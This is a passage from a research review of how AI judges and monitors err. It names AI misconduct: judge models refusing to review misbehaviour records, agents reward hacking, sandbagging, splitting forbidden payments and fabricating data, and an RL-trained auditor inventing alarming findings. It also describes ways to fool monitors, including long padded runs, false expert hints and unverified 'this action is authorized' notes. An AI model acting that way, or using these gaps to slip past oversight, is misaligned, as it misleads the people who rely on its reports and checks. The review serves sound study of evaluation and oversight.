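Kumar and colleagues also ran two other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs about 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash for input and 10 times as much for output. On the 1,100 claims, the three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The lowest score with the document was almost 19 points above the highest score without it, while the scores without it differed by at most about two points.

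The researchers found a similar gap on RAGTruth, the collection of assistants' answers that includes the home-extension example. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Opus scored 0.217 without the source, and Gemini scored 0.336 with it. In answers that contained no errors, judges without the source flagged between 73% and 80% of the text, and judges with it still flagged 25% to 57%.

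Ability did help on one measure, in which a small model used a looser standard to decide whether a complaint pointed at a marked error. On that measure, blind Opus found 79% of the errors and the two cheaper judges found about 61%, but even the weakest informed judge found 91%. Three judges cover a narrow range of ability, and Kumar and colleagues describe the flat scores as a plateau among those three, not a limit on what a blind judge can do.

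### What a blind judge uses in place of evidence

The factual questions give the clearest sign that something other than evidence sets the judge's leaning. The judge flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The question contains no evidence about whether the answer is right, so an ideal judge could have ignored it. Kumar and colleagues had expected the question to help. They think it prompted the judge to form its own idea of the answer and then reject answers that didn't match. They can't be sure, because the wording of the two prompts also differed.

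In the same result, the judge had a surprisingly high d′ of 1.6 even though it saw the answer without the question. The false answers in that dataset must often look different from the true ones, so the answer alone gave the judge some evidence. On RAGTruth, adding the question made little difference to the same judge, which found slightly fewer errors and raised slightly more false alarms.

A blind judge moved back towards approval when it had to write out the relevant facts from memory before ruling. It flagged 43% of the correct answers rather than 54%, but it also caught only 65% of the false ones, down from 83%. Its c fell from about +0.5 to +0.1, and it became worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Perhaps it wrote down facts that fitted the answer and then found that the answer agreed with them.

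A check for internal contradictions had a much larger effect on RAGTruth. False alarms fell from 12.4 per error-free answer to 4.3, but the share of errors found also fell, from 65% to 30%. Most of these errors contradict a source but are consistent with the rest of the answer, so the check made the judge flag fewer claims without giving it more information about which ones were wrong.

Irrelevant evidence had the reverse effect. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source for a different question, of the same type and length, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge also found 76% of the real errors, up from 61%, presumably because it objected more often overall. With the right source, it found 92% and raised 7.5 false alarms.

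Even a correct reference answer can make a judge harsher. The news dataset includes a human-written summary of each article. When the judge saw that summary beside the article, it flagged 70% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% when it saw only the article. A good summary may mention something that another good summary leaves out, and the judge seems to have treated the omission as a fault. On the factual questions, which have one right answer each, the judge was more accurate with a reference answer (balanced accuracy 0.919) than with the source (0.852).

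Instructions about what counts as a fault also matter. Kumar and colleagues tested judging on 166 RAGTruth answers with every combination of the source, the question and a precise list of requirements. Access to the source accounted for the whole gain in errors found. The list of requirements removed the most false alarms, about 3.6 per error-free answer, but didn't help the judge find errors. This roughly fits the view's prediction that evidence determines how well a judge tells faulty claims from sound ones, while the prompt determines how readily it objects. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and a broader version they had committed to in advance failed.

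All of these prompts asked for defects. Kumar and colleagues did not test prompts that ask a blind judge to confirm that an output is acceptable, so we can't tell from their results how often judges in ordinary use would lean towards rejection. The results do show that a blind judge can reject most of the good work it sees. This matters in practice because a system that revises its answers to satisfy such complaints can end up with worse answers.

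### Suspicious monitors

Even when a monitor has the evidence, enough surrounding material can make it too suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. The monitor rated each run for suspicion from 1 to 5. The runs came in pairs that were identical except that one contained a violation, such as a payment to an address with one letter changed. The researchers then lengthened the runs with irrelevant searches of emails and files.

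In short runs, the monitors gave the harmful version a clearly higher suspicion score. In runs beyond 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), they sometimes rated the harmless version as more suspicious, and beyond 50,000 the average difference was close to zero. A difference of zero shows that the scores no longer distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones. This could happen because harmless runs score higher or because harmful runs score lower. Yang and colleagues report both as possible failures, though they consider excess suspicion the main one.

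Their remedy uses one model to extract the relevant facts from the run and another to give a score based only on those facts. This restored a difference of more than 1.5 points for most types of violation, even in the longest runs. It also had a side effect that fits the view well. When an agent split one large forbidden payment into several small ones, the neutral list of facts sometimes made the pattern look ordinary, and suspicion scores fell even though the violation was the same.

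Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave no verdict on those split payments. In runs of up to 40,000 tokens, it refused every time, apparently because it thought it was being asked to help launder money. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports the same problem with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, which declined to review records of agents' misbehaviour.

Hall and Thompson's study is about false alarms, but it needs to be read carefully as evidence that judges lean one way. They reused *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 records of agent runs from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Human reviewers had labelled some of the agents as cheating on a task's scoring (*reward hacking*) or deliberately underperforming (*sandbagging*). Hall and Thompson had five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, audit the records. At a cutoff where an auditor flagged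 5% of the harmless runs, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. When auditors caught more, they also raised more false alarms.

For sandbagging, those figures give a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about −0.4, so at the cutoff the experimenters chose, the auditor leans slightly towards approval. It would still produce many false alarms where misconduct is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve sandbagging, the auditor catches 80 of them and flags 495 harmless ones, so 86% of its flags are wrong. The rarity of misconduct is enough to explain this, though someone reading the flags might well conclude that the auditor is too quick to flag runs. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not for catching almost every case.

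METR's own tests on these records are also relevant to the data-processing argument. Access to the agent's written reasoning made a large difference for sandbagging but little for reward hacking. Cheating usually shows in an agent's code, whereas an agent that fails on purpose can produce the same code as one that fails honestly. METR created most of the sandbagging cases by instructing a model to underperform, and it warns that many are more obvious than real ones would be.

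Training can also make an auditor too ready to accuse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover planted bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for alarming findings, or just for finding the planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming results or assert conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by making half of the training targets harmless. The resulting auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 on a measure of avoiding false positives. They report that including harmless targets was necessary to keep false positives low, which makes sense because an auditor trained only on targets with planted behaviour is never penalised for a false accusation.

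### Lie detection in different settings

One model can also lean in opposite directions on the same kind of question. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments on recordings of people, which found both a truth bias and its reverse. Michigan State University (2025) counts more than 19,000 "AI participants" in these experiments, but all of them were the same model, gemini-1.5-flash, playing different characters.

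According to the study's preprint, the model judged 71.7% of people talking about their feelings towards friends to be truthful. It judged more than three quarters of those questioned about cheating to be liars. The preprint describes a strong bias towards guilt when people denied wrongdoing. The model's accuracy was below 58% in every setting, so it had little usable evidence in either case. It seems to have relied on assumptions about each situation, that people usually mean what they say about friends and that someone under interrogation has probably done something wrong.

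When a realistic proportion of the people questioned were liars, accuracy fell to 15.9%, as one would expect from a judge that calls most people liars when most are honest.

### Example verdicts that raise approvals but do not lower them

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found that examples of rejection did not make a judge stricter by about as much as examples of approval made it more lenient. The two effects should be similar in size if the prompt can push a judge either way. In the study, a model answered questions about video clips, and Llama-3.1-8B judged each answer against a reference. The judge's prompt contained four worked examples with "yes" or "no" verdicts. The researchers changed only these examples, using the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout. Two people also labelled the answers, and another AI model settled their disagreements.

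On the NExT-QA dataset, where the human labels approved 56.5% of the answers, the judge gave these results:

| "Yes" verdicts in the examples | Approved | False approvals | False rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| 2 of 4 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 of 4 (different examples) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.8 | −1.1 |

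Three approving examples moved the cutoff a long way but left discrimination within its usual range, while three rejecting examples hardly moved the cutoff. On the other dataset, MSVD-QA, approvals rose to 19.5 points above the human figure with three approving examples and stayed within a point of it with three rejecting ones.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that a judge has no fixed leaning. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards approval, so approving examples reinforce that leaning, while rejecting examples must first overcome it. Their figures support this explanation only modestly. With balanced examples, the judge approved slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than human labellers did, and its c was close to zero. They did not record how close the judge came to the other verdict in each case, which would have tested the explanation directly.

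Other reasons for caution are that the judge was a small model and that it had the reference answer, so it was not blind. Only one set of examples leaned toward approval and only one toward rejection, and the approving set also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix is unlikely to explain a jump of this size, because accuracy differed by only about nine points between types. They did not test a set with four rejections out of four.

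The pattern is less one-sided when the prompt contains a single example. On NExT-QA, the judge approved 55.1% of answers with no example, about 56% with one rejecting example and 61% with one approving example. On MSVD-QA, it approved 77.7% with no example, 71% with a rejecting example and 78.4% with an approving one. However, the model that answered the questions also saw the examples in these runs, and they changed its answers, so the judge may not be responsible for the drop to 71%.

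Prompt designers tend to choose good answers as examples, and Ahmad and colleagues think this unintentionally makes many judges lenient. The single approving example in the student-feedback prompt may have had this effect. In the video tests, however, the gap between one approving and one rejecting example was only five to seven points. Even if an effect of that size carried over to the stronger judges in the feedback study, it would explain only a small part of their leniency.

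## The view that better judges with better tools outgrow the problem

Llama-3.1-8B, the judge in the video tests, is a small model, and like most of the judges described so far, it could read only what the researchers put in its prompt. This suggests a more hopeful view, that false approval is a weakness of poor judges and of judges that see only a transcript. A more capable judge will notice more faults, and a judge that can open files, run code and search the web won't have to take claims on trust. If this view is right, false approvals should become rare as models improve, even if no one corrects the judge's leaning toward approval.

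### Stronger judges are harder to sway

Some support for this view comes from tests of whether judges are swayed by things that should not matter, such as answer order and harmless padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four Qwen3 models of increasing size with four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Each judged pairs from LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs, twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. The smallest Qwen model changed its verdict on 32% of the pairs, while the MiniMax models changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%. A measure of how much padding swayed the judge fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.96).

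These results are weak evidence about false approval, however. A judge that must pick the better of two answers cannot approve both or reject both, so it can lose its preference for the first answer and still accept false claims. Accuracy also improved clearly only from the smallest Qwen model to the next smallest, and only on two of the four datasets, after correction for multiple tests. On PandaLM, another set of paired answers, the largest Qwen model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%.

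A judge can also be consistent without being right. Norman and colleagues found that two judges in commercial use gave nearly the same verdicts when shown the same material again, but were severely biased towards one position.

In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. A researcher who works on debate described how judges handle dishonest debaters in a comment on *Unfaithful Reasoning Can Fool Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, a June 2025 post by Arnav, Bernabeu Perez and colleagues. The researcher reported that weaker judges often believed a dishonest debater despite clear evidence of the lie, that prompting rarely got them to consider that a debater might be lying, and that a more capable judge mostly removed the problem. The researcher suspected that a good monitor needs some minimum level of ability, whatever the ability of the model it watches.

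The report is informal and gives no figures, and the researcher's team had not seriously tried training the weaker judges instead. It fits the 2024 trivia test, in which weaker judges rejected far fewer wrong answers. In both cases, however, the judge was shown the evidence against the false answer.

### Judges that can answer the question themselves

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested more directly how a judge's ability affects its judgments. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, such as how to account for a two-year telephone lease. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the responses, so the researchers knew whether each judge had been able to answer the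 question itself.

The table shows how well each judge agreed with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
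| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Judges' verdicts were only slightly better than chance on questions they could not answer themselves. GPT-4o answered the most finance questions correctly and Yi barely a third, but GPT-4o's verdicts on the questions it could not answer were no better than Yi's on the questions Yi could not answer. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because the questions it could not answer were probably harder. More capable judges did better mainly because they could answer more of the questions. Even the small Qwen model, when given an expert's answer to compare against, agreed with the markers more than GPT-4o did without one.

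Kappa doesn't show whether the errors were approvals or rejections, but other results suggest they were approvals. Judges approved their own incorrect responses more often than other models' incorrect responses, and the gap was especially large when they had no reference or had written the reference themselves. A judge that gets a question wrong is likely to accept the same mistake in a response it grades. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) also reports leniency in experiments in three languages.

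A reference answer has to be right to be useful. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. When they deliberately gave judges wrong references, the judges rejected many correct responses, although a judge sometimes detected the error and overruled the reference. References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed worked nearly as well as references that experts wrote from scratch, so people can check answers instead of writing them.

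Giving a judge a reference answer does not improve its judgment. Kumar and colleagues point out that a correct answer to a factual question largely repeats the reference, which makes it easy to approve. For school mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, the most precise check they measured was an ordinary program that compared the answer with the answer key.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would presumably answer more of the finance questions. But companies also want judges for their newest models, whose mistakes tend to be on questions that are also hard for the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows mathematically that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts with true labels can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. For example, an evaluation that would need 1,000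 expert labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge.

### Why more judges add little

A company that cannot get a better judge might use several, but the fourteen judges of student feedback tended to miss the same faults, and other judges share their mistakes too. When Yang, Hou and Yang ran a Qwen judge repeatedly on LLMBar, the correlation between the errors of different runs was between 0.94 and 0.97. For K votes whose errors have correlation ρ, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent votes is

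K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

Five votes whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, so the four extra votes add almost nothing. The smallest Qwen judge scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. The MiniMax judges' errors had correlations of about 0.7, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Mixing models from different companies also gave smaller gains than independent errors would have produced.

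*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors with a quite different kind of judge, a cheaper and faster system called a decision model. The decision model was confident but wrong, according to human labels, on 84 items. On 73 of those, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the labels may themselves be mistaken, which would also make several judges disagree with them in the same way.

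### A judge of formal mathematics

Mathematics seems a promising field for the hopeful view because a program can check proofs, but the program cannot check whether a theorem is the one its author meant. When mathematicians write a theorem and its proof in a language called Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks whether the proof establishes the theorem as written. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which an agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% were faithful to the original.

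Che and colleagues asked a judge, Qwen3.5-122B, whether such translations were faithful, using 1,487 statements with known labels. The judge rejected 87% of the unfaithful ones, and its overall accuracy of 84.5% implies that it approved about 80% of the faithful ones. These rates give a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about +0.1, compared with 1.1 and −1.2 for the typical judge of student feedback. This judge therefore discriminated much better and had almost no bias toward approving or rejecting. It was weaker on harder material. It rejected 78 of 143 graduate-level statements, and only 40 of those rejections were right.

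Che and colleagues also gave the judge evidence from the kernel, such as a counterexample showing that a statement was false. This evidence was very reliable. It counted against 47 statements, only two of which were labelled faithful, and both of those are in fact false when n = 0. But it exposed only about one in twenty of the unfaithful statements, because most of them were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which the evidence could not show. Adding it to the judge's prompt left the judge's accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.0%.

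### How a judge with tools works

Tools should matter more when the missing fact is something that the judge can look up. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe two such cases. The transcript of an agent's run may leave out the state of the files or database afterwards, or a claim may depend on a fact that the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. An ordinary judge returns a verdict from the output x and the supplied context C:

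verdict = J(x, C).

A judge with tools works in a loop. Suppose an agent reports that it has copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge begins with a state s₀, which contains the report and the task. It chooses an action a, for example a query that counts the new records, and receives an observation o, perhaps the number 200. It then updates its state,

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),

and decides what to check next, such as whether a required field is filled in. When it stops, after T steps, it gives a verdict based on everything it has gathered, g(s_T). Some systems follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check in light of the last result.

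Each observation raises the limit that the data-processing inequality sets on the verdict, though a given judge may still fall well short of it.

A survey by You and colleagues compared five judges of this kind on three shared benchmarks and found uneven gains over ordinary judges. The benchmarks mostly concern which answer people prefer, so the judges may have had little to look up. The survey calls for tests designed around the search for evidence.

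### What a false hint does to a judge with tools

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the full record of each agent run and tools for inspecting the result. Each judge ruled on about 980 runs from five datasets, which covered databases, file systems, web research, terminal work and software repairs. The researchers then checked the verdicts against each dataset's own automatic tests.

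The judge first ruled on every run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. The researchers then added a sentence to its instructions saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict, and the judge ruled three more times. This hint was false whenever the judge's original verdict was right.

Without the hint, the judges were right on 70.5% to 76.3% of the runs, so even with tools they got about a quarter wrong. The false hint then overturned many of their correct verdicts, and a judge's accuracy without the hint was a poor guide to how well it resisted. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate judge without the hint, reversed the largest share of its correct verdicts, 287 of 747 (38%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 78 of 731 (11%), and the two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, reversed 24% and 28%. If the hint had been applied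 only where it was false, Opus's accuracy would have dropped from 76.3% to 47.0%, the lowest of the four.

The hint moved judges in both directions, but usually more easily towards rejection. The table shows the share of correct verdicts it reversed across all four judges.

| Type of task | Good run, hint of failure: wrongly rejected | Bad run, hint of success: wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
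| File systems | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal work | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

Brown and colleagues suggest that software repairs are the exception partly because those runs contained passing tests that the agent had produced itself. It may be harder to persuade a judge to dismiss a passing test than to trust one. In other tasks, a hint of failure may be more persuasive because a judge can nearly always find some small shortcoming to justify a rejection. The table measures how judges respond to pressure, not which way they lean without a hint.

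In one of the database runs, the judge counted all 200 migrated records, spot-checked several and found that every requirement was met. It then rejected the run because the supposed expert had said that it failed. In another run, the agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it made up a table of 12 rows and analysed that instead. Without a hint, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When given a hint that the run had succeeded, it stopped at 11 calls, treated the made-up data as a minor concern and wrongly approved the work, rating it 95% complete.

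A panel of three models sorted the reversed verdicts by cause. In roughly 70% of those from Opus and Sonnet, the judge reached the right conclusion and then set it aside, as in the first case. The open-weight judges more often cut their checks short or invented a fault. The two Claude judges were also slightly more likely to give in on runs they investigated for longer, perhaps because those runs were harder to judge.

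Deferring to an expert is sometimes correct. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and makes errors independently of the judge. If the expert reports failure, a judge that was 76% sure of success should lower its estimate to about 26% and change its verdict. But the judge that counted the 200 records had been 99% sure when it saw no hint. The same report should have lowered its estimate only to about 92%, so it should still have approved the run.

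Hints also corrected some wrong verdicts, which makes the problem harder to fix. In tests on Sonnet, adding a one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned by the hint from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts corrected by the hint from 30% to 12%. The researchers knew what sort of hint to expect when they wrote the warning, so it might work less well against other kinds.

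In a related test, Sonnet listed the types of error in failed runs, and the phrasing of the hint made a large difference. When told in a note that the run contained certain errors, Sonnet reported 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When told that the errors had been flagged and needed checking, it reported 22%. People who pass on a colleague's suspicions to an AI judge would therefore do better to present them as things to check.

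### Which claims each remedy can settle

Tools are the right remedy when the evidence is still available but the judge has not seen it. Expensive blind judges did no better than cheap ones, which suggests that ability alone does little in such cases. A query can show a database's current contents, but it can't show what the agent read an hour earlier unless something kept a record. The judge must also act on what it finds, and the experiments with false hints suggest that neither ability nor tools ensure that it will.

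When a judge has the evidence but can't interpret it, the natural remedy is a more capable judge, though a correct reference answer can sometimes be enough. Tools that run programs or check proofs can also help. But judges and tools have to keep improving as the models under review improve, because those models' mistakes become subtler and harder to catch.

Neither a better judge nor better tools can settle a claim while nobody knows the answer. A search will return the same inconclusive literature the experts have read. A more capable model may eventually solve the problem, and if it produces a formal proof, a proof checker can verify it, although somebody must still confirm that it proves the intended theorem. Until then, even a better judge's error rate on such questions is unknown.

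## Whether judges treat missing evidence as a reason to approve

The three views lead to different predictions about claims that lack evidence. If judges approve by default, they should accept a claim without support. If they have no fixed leaning, some will accept it and others won't. If only weak judges approve unsupported claims, strong ones should notice that the evidence is missing and withhold approval. Several experiments from 2026 tested these predictions by keeping the claim the same and changing only what accompanied it.

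### An official record with gaps

An answer can quote a document correctly and still be wrong because a newer document has replaced it. To help a judge catch such errors, a company may give it a record of which documents have replaced which. These records are rarely complete, and an old document looks current if its replacement is missing from the record.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how judges handle such gaps. They used 48 RFCs (numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet), each of which had been replaced by a newer one. For each, they wrote a faulty answer that cited the old RFC after its replacement had appeared. For example, one answer cited RFC 2821, on e-mail delivery, which RFC 5321 has replaced. The judge saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but the researchers had cut any sentence in the abstracts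 that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. They counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

They then deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so it listed those 24 old RFCs as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 faults each judge caught, first from the texts alone and then with the damaged record presented in four ways.

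| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled as unverified | With a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the "in force" line, every judge missed some faults it had caught without the line, and none caught any new ones. Gemini and Claude both caught the e-mail fault when they had only the texts, but missed it when they also had the record. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge raised no objection.

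The drop did not depend on which replacements the researchers deleted. When they repeated the test with a second random choice, every judge again missed some faults it had caught before the deletions and caught no new ones. Over the 36 different faults in the two tests, the share caught fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 each for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude. Thirty-six faults are too few to rank the judges. In a pilot with a different set of deletions, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 faults it had caught before.

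Following the record was reasonable. When it was complete, the four judges together caught 191 of 192 faults. It also reduced false alarms. Shah and colleagues paired each fault with a correct answer that cited an RFC which a newer one had amended but not replaced. Using the texts alone, each judge wrongly flagged between six and nine of these 48 answers. With the record, three judges flagged none and Claude flagged four.

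The damaged record listed both the 24 faulty answers and the 48 correct ones as citing documents in force, so within this group the line could not help a judge tell them apart. Yet it changed Gemini from a slightly strict judge to an extremely lenient one, and Gemini also stopped using most of what it could infer from the texts. Its c moved from about +0.3 to −2.0, and its d′ fell from about 2.9 to 0.6 (counting its perfect score on the correct answers as half an error).

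A record that omits half of all replacements lists every current document and half of the replaced ones as in force. The line is therefore twice as likely to appear for a current document as for a replaced one, so by Bayes' rule it should halve the odds of a replacement. A judge that was 95% sure of a replacement from the texts should still have been about 90% sure after reading the line. But the judges didn't know how much was missing, and a judge that believed the record was complete would have been right to follow it.

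### Why a true statement did not help

The judges may have missed these faults because they believed the record's false description of replaced documents as "in force". Shah and colleagues tested this by changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true. Gemini caught five more faults, Claude two more and GPT-5.5 one more, while Gemma still caught none. None of these changes was statistically significant, although 24 faults are too few to rule out a small benefit. The judges still missed most of the faults when the record contained no false statement. They seem to have taken the lack of a recorded replacement as evidence that there had been none, which would make sense only if the record were complete.

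Telling the judges about the record's weaknesses worked much better. When the same line was labeled as an unverified note from an automated tagger, or came with a warning that the record omitted some replacements, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most or all of the catches they had lost. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant because it had lost only eight. Gemma recovered at most 5 of the 13 it had lost.

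The false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 48 correct answers with the plain record, but it flagged 10 when the record was labelled as unverified and 8 when it came with the warning. It also flagged 8 when given the texts alone. The record was right about all 48, so a judge that weighed it against the texts in each case would have had little reason to flag them. The three judges appear to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

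Warnings don't always have this effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), judges saw random scores presented as earlier ones, and seven of the eight judges shifted their own scores. On a numerical task with GPT-4.1, a warning made the shift slightly larger. The warning about the RFC record may have worked better because it described a specific defect and the judge had other evidence to use.

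Some judges may also detect a conflict without reporting it. Shah and colleagues later reran the test with an extra option to report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Without it, Gemini had approved nearly all of these answers. Similarly, in Xu's test of conflicting evidence, models often identified a conflict when asked about it but still returned a firm verdict.

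Neither Gemini nor Qwen 2.5 32B approved answers by default. In the pilot, Gemini was shown only the question and the answer, and it raised some objection to all 24 faults but gave the right reason for only 11. Qwen, which was given both texts, caught 42 of 48 faults but wrongly rejected 43 of 48 answers that cited an old RFC on a date when it was still current. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those wrong rejections to five.

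### Permission that nobody has verified

A monitor often has to decide whether an agent has permission to do something, and it may have only a note to go on. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company's analytics. Another 16 requests were harmless, such as adding a new employee to the team calendar. Eleven monitors ruled on each action under four conditions:

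- The request did not mention permission.
- A note read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized".
- The note read only "this action is authorized".
- The note read "VERIFIED: this action is authorized".

The table shows the monitors' average approval of the risky actions.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
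| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

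The first column comes closest to testing the default verdict, because the request contains nothing about permission. Approval rates ranged from 4% to 92%, with six monitors below 50% and five above, as one would expect if judges have no fixed leaning.

All eleven monitors approved more often when given a note with a claim of permission but no evidence for it. The bare claim got almost as much approval as a verified one, with a difference of less than six points for every monitor. Seven monitors approved more often even when the claim was marked as unverified in the note. Qwen2.5-3B's approval rate rose from 4% with no claim to 99% with an unverified one.

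The other four monitors treated the mark as a warning and approved far more often without it. Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate rose from 5% to 60%, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 9% to 98%.

The bare note also omits the name of the agent that made the claim, so the missing word may not account for the whole effect. Hu tested this by changing only the mark. Qwen2.5-14B's approval rate was 16% with "UNVERIFIED" and 87% with "requester-reported", so the word had a large effect. Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 5% and 19%, compared with 60% with no mark, so saying who had made the claim was enough to lower its approval rate sharply.

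Hu also used prompts and agent actions from two existing sets of safety tests. On WildGuard, nine monitors approved an average of 16% of harmful prompts without a claim of permission, and 30% when a note said a supervisor had authorized the request. Their average approval of harmless prompts rose from 51% to 73%. Based on these averages, d′ stays near 1.1 while c falls from about +0.5 to zero, so the note made the monitors more lenient but hardly changed how well they could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Without the note, the monitors refused about half of the harmless prompts, so they were not approving by default.

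Most of these monitors are small, and a current leading model might handle the marks better. Accepting "this action is authorized" is also defensible, since in many systems that sentence would come from a component that checks permissions. The monitor has no way to detect that an earlier version of the note contained the word "unverified".

### How summaries and memory notes lose the doubt

That loss happens in ordinary use, without an attacker. Agents often pass work along in summaries or store short memory notes for later. Hu gave models notes with unverified claims of permission and had two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, check whether the doubt about those claims survived. It disappeared completely from 10% to 13% of 60 summaries, mostly those by the smallest summariser. One read "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization." Memory notes lost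 the doubt much more often, in 36% to 90% of cases depending on the model.

The task seems to matter more here than the model's ability to preserve a caveat. Llama-3.1-8B kept the caveat in all 12 of its summaries but left it out of 90% of its memory notes.

Hu then ran a complete chain: one model summarised the note, a second compressed the summary for storage, and a monitor ruled on the result. When three monitors could see the original mark, they approved an average of 3% of the risky actions but also rejected 68% of the harmless requests. After the chain, they approved 68% of the risky actions and rejected none of the harmless requests. If the zero rejections are again counted as half an error, the monitors' ability to tell the two groups apart (d′) is about 1.4 in both cases, while c moves from +1.2, a strong lean towards rejection, to −1.2, an equally strong lean towards approval.

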